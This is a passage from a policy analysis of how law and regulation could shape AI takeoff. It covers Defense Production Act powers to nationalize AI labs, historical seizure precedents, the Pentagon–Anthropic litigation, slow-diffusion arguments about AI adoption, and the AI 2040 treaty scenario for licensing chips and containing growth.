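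A third part of the act lets the government make loans, buy products in advance and pay companies to expand production. jhallard observes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that officials have mostly used the act to make useful projects profitable. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has gone partly to coal plants, transmission lines and a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Aschenbrenner had this kind of energy construction in mind, but the whole fund equals about 1% of what he thinks gas plants for the 2030 cluster would cost. New York officials have opposed the pipeline, and a federal payment does not by itself give the builder a permit.

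The act also gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they carry out a government-approved voluntary agreement, which could help AI companies share research or chips. Another section protects people from claims for damages when they comply with an order under the act. That might explain why a president would issue a formal order to companies that had already agreed to help, since their executives could then tell angry shareholders that they had no choice.

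The act no longer contains a general power to take property. The original version had one, but Congress let it expire in 1953, along with the powers to control wages and prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The transfer in *AI 2027* therefore goes beyond the clearest reading of the act. The President could probably order the five companies to run OpenBrain's work first, in return for payment. That would give OpenBrain much of what it needed and leave the companies' own researchers short of chips. Forcing the companies to sell their computers, or forbidding them to do research, would be much harder to justify.

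### Whether the act is in force

As of 5 December 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force, but most of it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Its main powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored them that November. The annual defense bill then moved their expiration from January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law set the 11 December date (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). It passed 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, so Congress does not seem eager to abolish the act. The act's antitrust defense and protection from damages do not expire.

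A short lapse would normally be an inconvenience, but in *AI 2027* the President's order comes only three months before the announcement of the special economic zones. A gap of about six weeks, like the one in 2025, would cover almost half of that time.

A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The bill would also limit control over the civilian distribution of a material to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That would prevent a president from using an allocation order to keep chips away from private companies permanently. It would do little to stop a fast takeover, because an order issued in November 2027 could last until about May 2029, and by then the United States and China have signed a treaty in the AI Futures Project's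 slowdown ending.

### Paying for a seizure, and finding the authority

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation, usually market value, when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so an AI company could claim compensation for its models and training methods as well as its buildings and chips.

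A government can also owe compensation when it leaves the owner in place but regulates very heavily. Courts usually consider the economic damage, the investors' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* suggests that limits on computing power or forced sharing of models could lead to claims for compensation if they made a private AI business unviable. The outcome of such claims would be hard to predict, since courts have upheld many severe regulations under this test.

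By a rough estimate, the token payments in *AI 2027* save $120 billion, and possibly several times that. OpenBrain gains 30% of the world's AI computing power. The AI Futures Project puts spending on data centers at $400 billion a year by early 2026, and 30% of a single year's spending at that rate is $120 billion. The computing power's market value in late 2027 could be higher, because spending continues to rise and every company wants more chips.

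Having to pay compensation makes a seizure expensive but rarely stops it. An owner can generally sue for the money afterwards, and a judge will not block an otherwise lawful taking just because the government hasn't paid yet. A lack of legal authority is a greater risk to the government, because a court can order officials to give the property back. In three American cases, the outcome depended heavily on what Congress had already approved.

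### Railroads, atomic energy and steel

President Woodrow Wilson took control of the nation's railroads on 28 December 1917, two days after announcing it. Rail traffic had become badly congested during the First World War, and the companies' own attempts to coordinate it had failed. In August 1916, before the country entered the war, Congress had passed a law that let the president take over transport systems in wartime. The owners kept their shares. In March 1918 Congress guaranteed them their average operating income from the three years to June 1917, and they got their lines back in March 1920.

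Federal control of the railroads also displaced state law. When North Dakota tried to enforce its own rates for journeys within the state, the Supreme Court sided with the federal administration in 1919. A government that ran AI data centers under a clear wartime statute might similarly be able to override some state rules that would bind a private operator. The railroads are the best precedent for Aschenbrenner's timetable, but a less convincing one for acting without Congress.

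The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 resembles his project more closely in substance. It gave the government ownership of fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that produced it. It also made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. President Harry Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, almost a year after Hiroshima, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947. Congress had few private owners to displace or pay because the government had financed most of the industry during the war, whereas private investors have supplied most of the money in the AI industry.

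Aschenbrenner uses nuclear power to reassure readers that private companies will eventually be allowed to sell civilian superintelligence. Nuclear power did become a private business, but slowly. American companies could not own reactors until 1954, when Congress changed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and could not own the nuclear fuel until 1964. Even the eight-year wait for reactors was longer than the time between his essays and 2030, when he expects superintelligence to arrive. If officials opened AI to civilian use at the same pace, patients and businesses would wait much longer for its benefits than they do in most takeoff scenarios.

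Truman's seizure of the steel industry was the fastest of the three and the least successful. On 8 April 1952, with a strike about to begin during the Korean War, he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued immediately. A district judge ruled against Truman on 29 April, and on 2 June the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three, holding that neither the Constitution nor any statute he relied on gave him the power to seize the mills.

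The Defense Production Act still contained a procedure for taking property at the time, but the government's lawyers had called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress let that procedure expire the next year, so a president who seized an AI company today would have fewer statutory options than Truman had. One that remains is in the conscription law of 1948, which allows the president to take possession of a plant if its owner refuses certain orders for goods meant exclusively for the armed forces. An AI company could argue that it sells a general commercial service, and that a model is not the kind of article Congress had in mind.

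The main difference between the railroad and steel cases was that Wilson had a statute that covered his action and Truman did not. Both presidents acted within days. The steel case also shows how quickly a court can act when the facts are simple and the companies are determined. In *AI 2027*, a ruling as fast as the steel one, 55 days after the President's order, would arrive in January 2028, before OpenBrain had regained its lead.

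### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first serious test of cooperation came in 2026, over a $200 million contract that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes. According to Claw Times's summary of reporting by The Atlantic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get the technology on the government's terms.

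That threat would have run into the act's limits. A rated order can give the Pentagon priority over other customers, but Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply a version of Claude without its usual restrictions or offer the terms the Pentagon wanted. No court has decided the point, because the Pentagon took a different approach. By early March 2026 it had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation no American AI company had received before, as TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) notes. The label restricts the military's use of Claude and its use by contractors on Pentagon work.

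The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

| | Designation under a military purchasing law | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early decision | Suspended in late March 2026 | Left in force in April 2026 |
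| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Central finding | The Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic for its speech | The Pentagon had enough evidence of a security risk |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in Washington, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. But the loss matters more than the victory for Anthropic's Pentagon business, because either designation is enough to keep Claude out of much military work.

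On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are only limited evidence for that forecast.

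The dispute weakens the AI Futures Project's assumption that companies will cooperate. One leading company gave up a large customer and went to two courts over conditions far milder than the loss of its research program. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the Pentagon, so willingness to cooperate varies between companies. The President in *AI 2027* needs all five trailing companies to cooperate. If each had an 80% chance of doing so, and they decided independently, all five would cooperate only about a third of the time.

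The companies would probably not decide independently, and the offer in *AI 2027* is very different from the choice Anthropic faced. Anthropic had to choose between a contract and its conditions on how the military could use Claude. The executives in *AI 2027* are worried about a dangerous rival and get a share in controlling it. Someone who refused to help with autonomous weapons could still accept that offer, perhaps for similar reasons. Anthropic's dispute is better evidence of how companies respond to pressure than of how they would respond to a partnership.

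It also shows that the government can do a lot to a company that resists. The Supreme Court stopped Truman because no statute authorized his action, whereas the Pentagon had a statute and two judges were willing to accept its assessment of the danger. More powers of that kind would support the gradual takeover that Convergence Analysis expects, although excluding a company from government work is very different from running it. An AI company that needs federal contracts, export licences and electricity might give in without a seizure, which would also explain why Aschenbrenner puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks.

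Anthropic's case has already lasted longer than *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending takes to reach the opening of the zones. In a takeoff that fast, the final judgment could come too late to matter, so the early decision on whether to suspend the government's action would be more important. Anthropic won that decision in San Francisco and lost it in Washington.

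## Slow-diffusion accounts: law and institutions hold the pace down

Officials can use special economic zones or a government-run AI project to remove legal barriers within months. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, and they see legal barriers as only one cause of delay. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They intend the argument to hold even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because they think the delay comes afterwards, while people turn the methods into products, learn when to trust them and reorganize their work.

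### Four processes with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor use four terms to describe how AI moves from the laboratory into the economy. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which for a disruptive technology may require new kinds of firms, norms and laws. Invention can advance suddenly without speeding up the other three.

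They expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A major reason is safety, because more complex models fail in ways that are hard to anticipate.

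The main example is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This input predicted sepsis very well in the test data, but a prediction is of little use once a doctor has started treatment.

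The sepsis tool is good evidence that complex models need testing in real use, but weaker evidence that the law blocks unproven models, because this one reached hospitals.

Electrification took decades, and permits had little to do with the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept the old layout, in which belts and gears carried power from a central source. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. If AI follows the same course, most of its benefits would take many years to arrive even if a government waived every AI rule tomorrow.

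Rules on testing can also affect how fast AI systems improve. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced data that improved the driving further. That took more than two decades because developers could not safely expand each round of testing very far. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from patients, customers or whole organizations. If they are right, law could slow a takeoff in AI ability as well as one in economic output. Much of coding is an exception, since a computer can check the work without anyone's permission.

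### Why AI may not make lawyers cheaper

Legal services are a useful test of the slow-diffusion argument because language models already do much of the work well, and using them doesn't require building new factories. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and contracts, from what clients want, such as a settled dispute. They conclude that AI will make the documents cheaper but will not, by default, make the results cheaper.

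American states forbid people without a law licence from applying legal knowledge to someone's particular circumstances, and in some states doing so is a felony, so a company that wants to offer AI legal advice must first find out whether it is allowed to. The effects are visible in debt collection. Debt lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York lets defendants reply by ticking boxes on a form, but one box concerns "laches", a defence based on unreasonable delay.

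The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form, and asked a federal court to rule that the First Amendment protected them. It won in 2022, but an appeals court overturned the decision in September 2025. An AI system could explain the form cheaply to every defendant in the state, but its developer would face the same legal uncertainty. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover software. LegalZoom, which automates routine documents, has faced lawsuits over unauthorized practice in Missouri, North Carolina, California and New Jersey since 2011.

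AI could lower some legal fees without giving legal advice. A 2017 study of 40,000 customers of Clio, a legal software company, found that lawyers got paid for only 1.6 hours of an average eight-hour day. They spent much of the rest finding clients, doing administrative work and collecting payments, and no licensing rule prevents AI from helping with those tasks.

Even if states abolished their licensing rules, many clients would still be paying lawyers to beat an opponent. If both sides get better tools, both do more work and neither gains much. Curl and colleagues see a precedent in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant documents. Digital search could have made discovery cheaper, but digital records also multiplied, and lawyers could demand huge numbers of documents or bury their opponents in irrelevant ones. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average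 annual spending on large cases rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. One trade association estimated that the parties hand over more than a thousand pages for each page shown at trial.

These figures don't prove that digitization raised costs, and Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence on discovery is limited. The thousand-page estimate also comes from lawyers who defend companies in civil suits and have an interest in making discovery look wasteful. The mechanism is still plausible, and it implies that competition between opponents delays the benefits of AI but probably speeds up its adoption, because a lawyer whose opponent uses AI can't easily do without it.

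The last bottleneck is the time people need to decide cases and understand what they sign. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold, while the Constitution probably requires human judges in federal courts. Contracts have a similar limit. If drafting an agreement takes forty hours and understanding it takes ten, even instant drafting makes the job only five times as fast. Clients could sign without reading, as most people do with privacy policies. Curl and colleagues think they shouldn't, but they call this a value judgment, so it doesn't predict what clients in a hurry will do.

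States have both loosened and tightened the rules on legal practice without pressure from a foreign rival. Arizona abolished its limits on who may own a law firm, and Utah let firms apply for waivers of its ownership and practice rules. Lawyers and business groups asked the supreme courts of both states to restrict these programs. Arizona's court left its program unchanged, and the number of authorized firms rose from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah's court raised its entry requirements, and the number fell from 39 to 11, although the program had received only twenty complaints.

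Utah later waived medical rules for Doctronic's prescription renewals, so a state can be strict with one profession and lenient with another. This may be partly because the state supreme court regulates lawyers, while the legislature created the program that Doctronic uses.

### Regulation as an objection to explosive growth

Some economists instead start from the expectation that AI able to replace most human labor would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. It then considers nine objections, starting with regulation.

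Their simplest model shows why they take such growth seriously. People cannot quickly produce more human workers, but they can invest in more AI workers, which raise output and pay for still more investment. With standard assumptions about how labor and capital combine, output grows by more than 30% a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost of the computing power that replaces one worker and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated c at about $15,000 from the hardware prices of the time. The economy would then need to save about 20% of its output, which many countries have done.

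The formula has no term for law, but legal requirements could raise c. For example, a state might require a licensed person to supervise each AI worker, or demand expensive insurance. If such rules doubled the cost to $30,000, the necessary savings rate would rise to about 32%. At $60,000 it would be about 53%, which very few economies have ever approached. Such rules could therefore prevent explosive growth in this model without banning anything, although cheaper computing would offset the added cost over time.

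A ban could slow growth more if it covered something the rest of the economy needs. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues on "Baumol effects", in which essential tasks that are hard to make more productive hold back the whole economy. Aghion's team considered tasks that are hard to automate, but a task that the law reserves for people could have the same effect.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could prevent explosive growth altogether. They doubt it would, because governments would generally have to cooperate for a long time and perhaps control many developers. The incentives to build and use AI would be very strong, and falling training costs would make developers harder to control. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and uncertainty about regulation is one reason they aren't more confident.

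Arithmetic shows why they think cooperation would have to be so wide. Suppose a country with a tenth of world output let AI do everything and grew at 50% a year, while strict rules kept everyone else at 3%. World growth would pass 30% after about seven years, because the permissive country would by then produce most of the world's output. In practice, the permissive country might run short of land, energy or export markets first. But a few strict countries could not prevent explosive growth by themselves, and their governments would see their share of the world economy shrink every year.

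### Whether fear of defeat would change the rules

Narayanan and Kapoor are much less worried about races. They point out that companies in industries such as meatpacking, mining and steamboats have often competed by cutting safety, because other people paid for the accidents. Those races ended when regulation made the companies pay. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Their self-driving evidence comes from only four companies, and they themselves cite social media as an industry where regulators acted too slowly.

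Regulation can stop a race between companies because one authority can bind them all, but no authority governs both the United States and China. Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that a country with lax rules suffers most of the resulting accidents itself, and so has no straightforward reason to race. They compare AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, set off no arms race. In April 2025 they saw "no indication" that governments were accepting more danger at home so that their AI industries could win. In their view, the United States and China were competing to build models, and this had not led to careless use.

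This argument explicitly excludes military AI, where fear of defeat would probably be strongest. The comparison with nuclear power also assumes that AI's benefits arrive gradually. A country that built few reactors lost some electricity, but under Scott Alexander's illustrative growth figures, a country that delayed automation would lose much of its economic weight relative to other countries.

A more ambitious reply is that countries gain power from using a technology widely, whoever invents it. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish connects Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. They write that Ding has shown that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations through their economies, with major effects on growth and power. On this view, a government that feared China should worry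 less about who has the best model and more about whether its own hospitals and factories use AI well.

Narayanan drew the same conclusion in a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He rejected the idea of a race to human-level AI because no single level of capability would produce the economic gains. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion made a similar point about armed forces, saying that they too would face significant friction in putting a model into use.

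But many legal barriers slow diffusion, so a government that accepted Ding's argument would have more reason to remove them than one that cared only about building the best model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, however, that regulation can also speed up diffusion. A 2000 federal law made electronic signatures valid and helped online commerce grow, and clear rules for small drones in 2016 led many more people to register and fly them. A frightened government would therefore have good reason to keep the rules that make AI trustworthy, but not those that mainly cause delay or protect existing businesses.

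Political paralysis could also preserve old rules. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that veto points and procedures accumulated over decades have crippled American policymaking. They admit that this paralysis makes unilateral executive action tempting, such as under the Defense Production Act. They are discussing restrictions on AI companies, but a president could find similar shortcuts for lifting restrictions.

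Governments can also act on fears that economists consider unfounded. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (quoted in Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). A leader who believes this may not wait for evidence about diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons why a government shouldn't panic, but they don't show that governments will stay calm.

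Their forecast could still be right if waiving the rules would save little time. That depends on what causes the delay.

| Cause of delay | Example | What a waiver would change |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on who may practise | AI advice for people sued over debts | Removes the delay |
| Clinical trials | New medicines, which can take 10–15 years to test | Shortens some steps, but treatments still take time to work |
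| Proof of reliability | The sepsis tool | Lets hospitals skip the proof, at their patients' risk |
| Opponents with the same tools | Discovery in lawsuits | Very little |
| Reorganization of work | Electric factories | Very little |

The forecast therefore assumes that governments will either keep most of their safety rules despite rivalry or find that lifting them doesn't speed up diffusion much.

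### Whether AI could do the adapting

Critics dispute the second possibility. An electric motor could not redesign a factory or train its workers, so people had to do both at human speed. A sufficiently capable AI system could do much of that work itself. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason to think any human task will stay out of AI's reach, including managing other AI systems. Developers could pay to record people at work, then train the next model on the recordings. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team raises six objections, the first of which is also to the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

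The critics' case is strongest for delays inside firms, because a new company that relied on AI from the start would have no old layout to rebuild and few employees to retrain. It is weaker for clinical trials and weakest for legal authority. Even if an AI system completed a licence application flawlessly, an official would still have to approve it.

If the critics are right, legal barriers would cause a larger share of the remaining delay. Governments would also gain more by waiving them, so the forecast would depend even more on how officials respond to a rival.

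Narayanan's best evidence against this reply comes from his team's tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. By reliability he means whether a system performs consistently, copes with small changes, detects its own mistakes and fails in ways that people can repair. A system that always fails on the same 30% of tasks is useful for the other 70%, but one that might fail on any task 30% of the time would be a poor choice to reorganize a hospital. However, these results describe past models, and developers now have a strong commercial reason to improve reliability.

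### The joint statement of 2025

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors published a list of their agreements in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans do faster and cheaper.

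Both sides also agree that AI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Such systems would, by definition, be better than people at adapting to change. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful, which accepts much of the critics' point. But they doubt that anyone will build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think developers would need feedback from real use, and laws governing that use would then delay strong AGI itself. *AI 2027* expects AI to automate AI research first, and its team's median dates for strong AGI at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

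The words "developed and deployed" don't cover a case in which strong AGI is developed but the law delays its deployment. A company might build it in 2030, for example, while licensing and approval laws kept it out of medicine and courtrooms for years. The two agreements don't settle whether that world would be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the unchanged hospitals as evidence that it was, while the *AI 2027* team could cite what the system was doing inside the company as evidence that it wasn't.

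The group also agreed on the need for independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They think that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but that current systems must not control critical infrastructure or government decisions on their own. None of their eleven points covers whether a government in a race would or should lift its existing rules.

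### What Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still held the theory after the advances of 2026. In his July keynote, Narayanan said it remains correct unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, breaks the pattern. He said software developers had adopted AI unusually quickly, but even their industry had barely begun to reorganize around it. He expects that stage to take decades.

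He also argued that recursive self-improvement would not automatically produce superintelligence or put everyone out of work. A laboratory could build a system that improves its successors, but it would still need clinical trials to find out whether a new drug cures cancer. This is a strong argument against expecting all diseases to disappear within months, but it is less relevant to software and AI research, where results are easier to check.

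The May essay narrows the theory's scope. Kapoor and Narayanan write that slow diffusion protects workers from sudden mass unemployment but not the public from misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organization to change. They want governments to respond by strengthening the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. They oppose requiring licences to release models, which they think would become more intrusive as the technology spread. So although existing legal barriers support their forecast, they don't want a new one for every new danger.

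Narayanan and Kapoor have become more reformist about existing rules, at least in emphasis. In 2025 they already warned that badly designed regulation could stifle useful AI. In the keynote, Narayanan said that regulation often "straight up prohibits" productive uses of today's systems and will have to change even where there are good reasons for it. In November 2026 the two researchers and Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a nonprofit to study the obstacles between AI's abilities and its effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of blocked progress and ask whether computer simulation could speed up drug testing.

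If STABL helped regulators shorten drug trials or open up legal advice, it would weaken barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow diffusion relies on. They would probably welcome that, since they present slow diffusion as a prediction rather than a goal. Legal barriers could then fall without a race or a crisis, because people who value institutions decided to improve them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory places the delay after invention, so better models alone cannot refute it. They have said that rapid adoption in tasks where mistakes are costly would count against it, as would recursive self-improvement. They had not seen such adoption in 2025. In the joint statement, they acknowledged that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this would be more likely if AI systems achieved recursive self-improvement.

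Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test for the second. They give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem whose solution human researchers have found but not yet published, so the agents can't find the answer online. The researchers who know the problem then judge the results. In the first two case studies, published in August 2026, the reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Two cases are limited evidence of what later models will do, and the team plans to repeat the test regularly as models improve.

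## Scenarios in which some barriers hold, others fall and new ones are built

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, which relies on rules that mostly exist already, *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) relies on rules that nobody has written yet. Its six authors, four of whom also wrote *AI 2027*, think that AI companies will probably build systems smarter than humans within one to ten years and that the companies have no adequate plan for controlling them. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop the race between AI companies, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Plan A* recommends this agreement and predicts its effects, including those on the economy.

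### An agreement to license chips and publish research

The story begins with the US Congress passing an AI Transparency Act in 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo described to Lawfare as worthwhile but too weak to end the race. By 2028 AI may be the most important issue in the presidential election, and the candidates debate five plans.

| Plan | What the United States does | How it deals with China |
|---|---|---|
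| D (the default) | Lets companies automate AI research at full speed | Tries to stay ahead |
| C | Slows down by a few months for safety | Keeps its lead |
| B | Slows down somewhat more | Holds China back with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Allows slow progress and makes companies publish their research | Makes a deal that each side can verify |
| S | Shuts down advanced AI research | Makes a deal to stop |

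Plan A starts with chips because few companies can design the most advanced ones and few factories can make them. The US and Chinese governments tell these firms to supply only licensed customers. The governments also trace existing chips through sales records and move them to jointly audited data centers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips and that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

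The inspection equipment would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, report that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data center. Each country would regulate its own companies and other countries would check that it did, with no global regulator running the system.

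The rules treat serving customers differently from building new models. Some data centers only answer users' questions, and users' conversations there stay as private as they are today. Slow connections between the chips would make it very inefficient to train a new model in these centers. In research data centers, companies must publish everything they do. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this would make the system less dependent on government regulators, who may lack expertise or fall under the influence of the companies they supervise. Outsiders could also see if an agency punished one company for something it let another do.

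The two governments also cap how capable AI systems may be and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they pause the increases at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers then use these systems to work out how to build something smarter safely. If the researchers fail, the pause can continue indefinitely.

In Ajeya Cotra's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), governments make the agreement's rules mainly through openness. They look at each other's research, discuss anything that worries them, and perhaps agree to ban it, rather than listing every dangerous technique in advance. In an example set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which could let an AI system learn on the job from relatively little data. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly and start a frantic debate.

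The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives governments no procedure for settling such a dispute other than destroying each other's computing power. This is a serious gap in a legal system. If Washington wanted to ban continual learning and Beijing did not, much would depend on whether the research could continue while they argued. Banning every new technique until both governments approve it would be safer, but would give each a veto over the other's industry. Allowing new techniques by default would favor whichever company moved first.

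The threat of destruction is deliberate, because if the deal collapsed after years of construction, the race would resume at a far more dangerous speed. Kokotajlo guesses that AI research goes about three times as fast with ten times the computing power, and so about ten times as fast with a hundred times as much. New data centers would have kill switches that either government could use. A cruder alternative would be for the United States to build its new data centers in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, where the rival power could easily seize them, though Kokotajlo expects that the owners would wreck the chips first.

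### Zones that contain growth

*AI 2027* uses special economic zones to free builders from ordinary rules, while *AI 2040* uses them to contain AI-based industry and protect everyone outside. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives two reasons for containing this industry: someone could use the technology that cures cancer to make a biological weapon, and uneven growth could start another arms race. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year, the American one would be nine times as large after ten years. He adds that the zones would keep 200-story factories out of people's backyards.

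The countries also limit how much the zones can produce. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, quotes the rule that production of robots and computing power may grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots, and demand so exceeds it that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. At that price, permits for all 80 million would cost $16 trillion, about half of US GDP in 2025. Every manufacturer in the zones would have a strong reason to lobby for a higher cap, free permits or a narrow legal definition of "robot".

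Even with these limits, US output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, which would make the economy about 60 times as large in seven years. The LessWrong reviewer finds that high and guesses 30% to 60% a year, which would multiply output by 6 to 27 over the same period. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the government supports people with a citizens' dividend.

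These figures imply that many existing barriers fall. A zone could hardly grow that fast if every factory waited years for building and environmental permits, so the plan seems to need the older kind of zone as well. Rules inside the zone would be looser than ordinary law on construction, but much stricter on secrecy, weapons and the number of robots. If only 8% of people work, most of the rules that reserve tasks for licensed professionals have also gone, or they leave those professionals very little to do.

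The reviewer thinks the robot cap would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person cap would shrink China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on how many robots each country already had. Democrats might also demand strict caps to protect jobs, while Republicans demand high ones to create wealth. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two.

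### What Plan A asks of politicians

China has good reasons to accept the deal. Its leaders share American worries about disruption and loss of control, and an enforced tie would improve their position because they are behind. Winning support in Washington is harder because the plan requires American companies to publish the research that maintains their lead, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months.

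Alexander says the scenario relies on trustworthy AI advisers for much of the political will. They would show voters and officials where each policy was likely to lead. They could help governments manage the abundance of the mid-2030s, but they would have to become good and widely trusted before 2029 to help with the agreement itself.

A different problem, raised by a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, is that a government might refuse to leave superintelligence with private companies if it believed the technology was close and dangerous. In an election dominated by AI, a candidate who promised to take over the companies would also have a simpler message than one who promised mutual inspections. Aschenbrenner likewise expects Washington to take control once it understands the stakes. Nationalization would conflict with the plan's aim of spreading AI among dozens of companies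 around the world.

A treaty would also have to last. Astral Codex Ten mentions the START agreements, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades until tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023. The last one expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The treaty in Plan A would have to hold for eleven years, from 2029 to 2040, and its inspections are far more intrusive than counting missiles.

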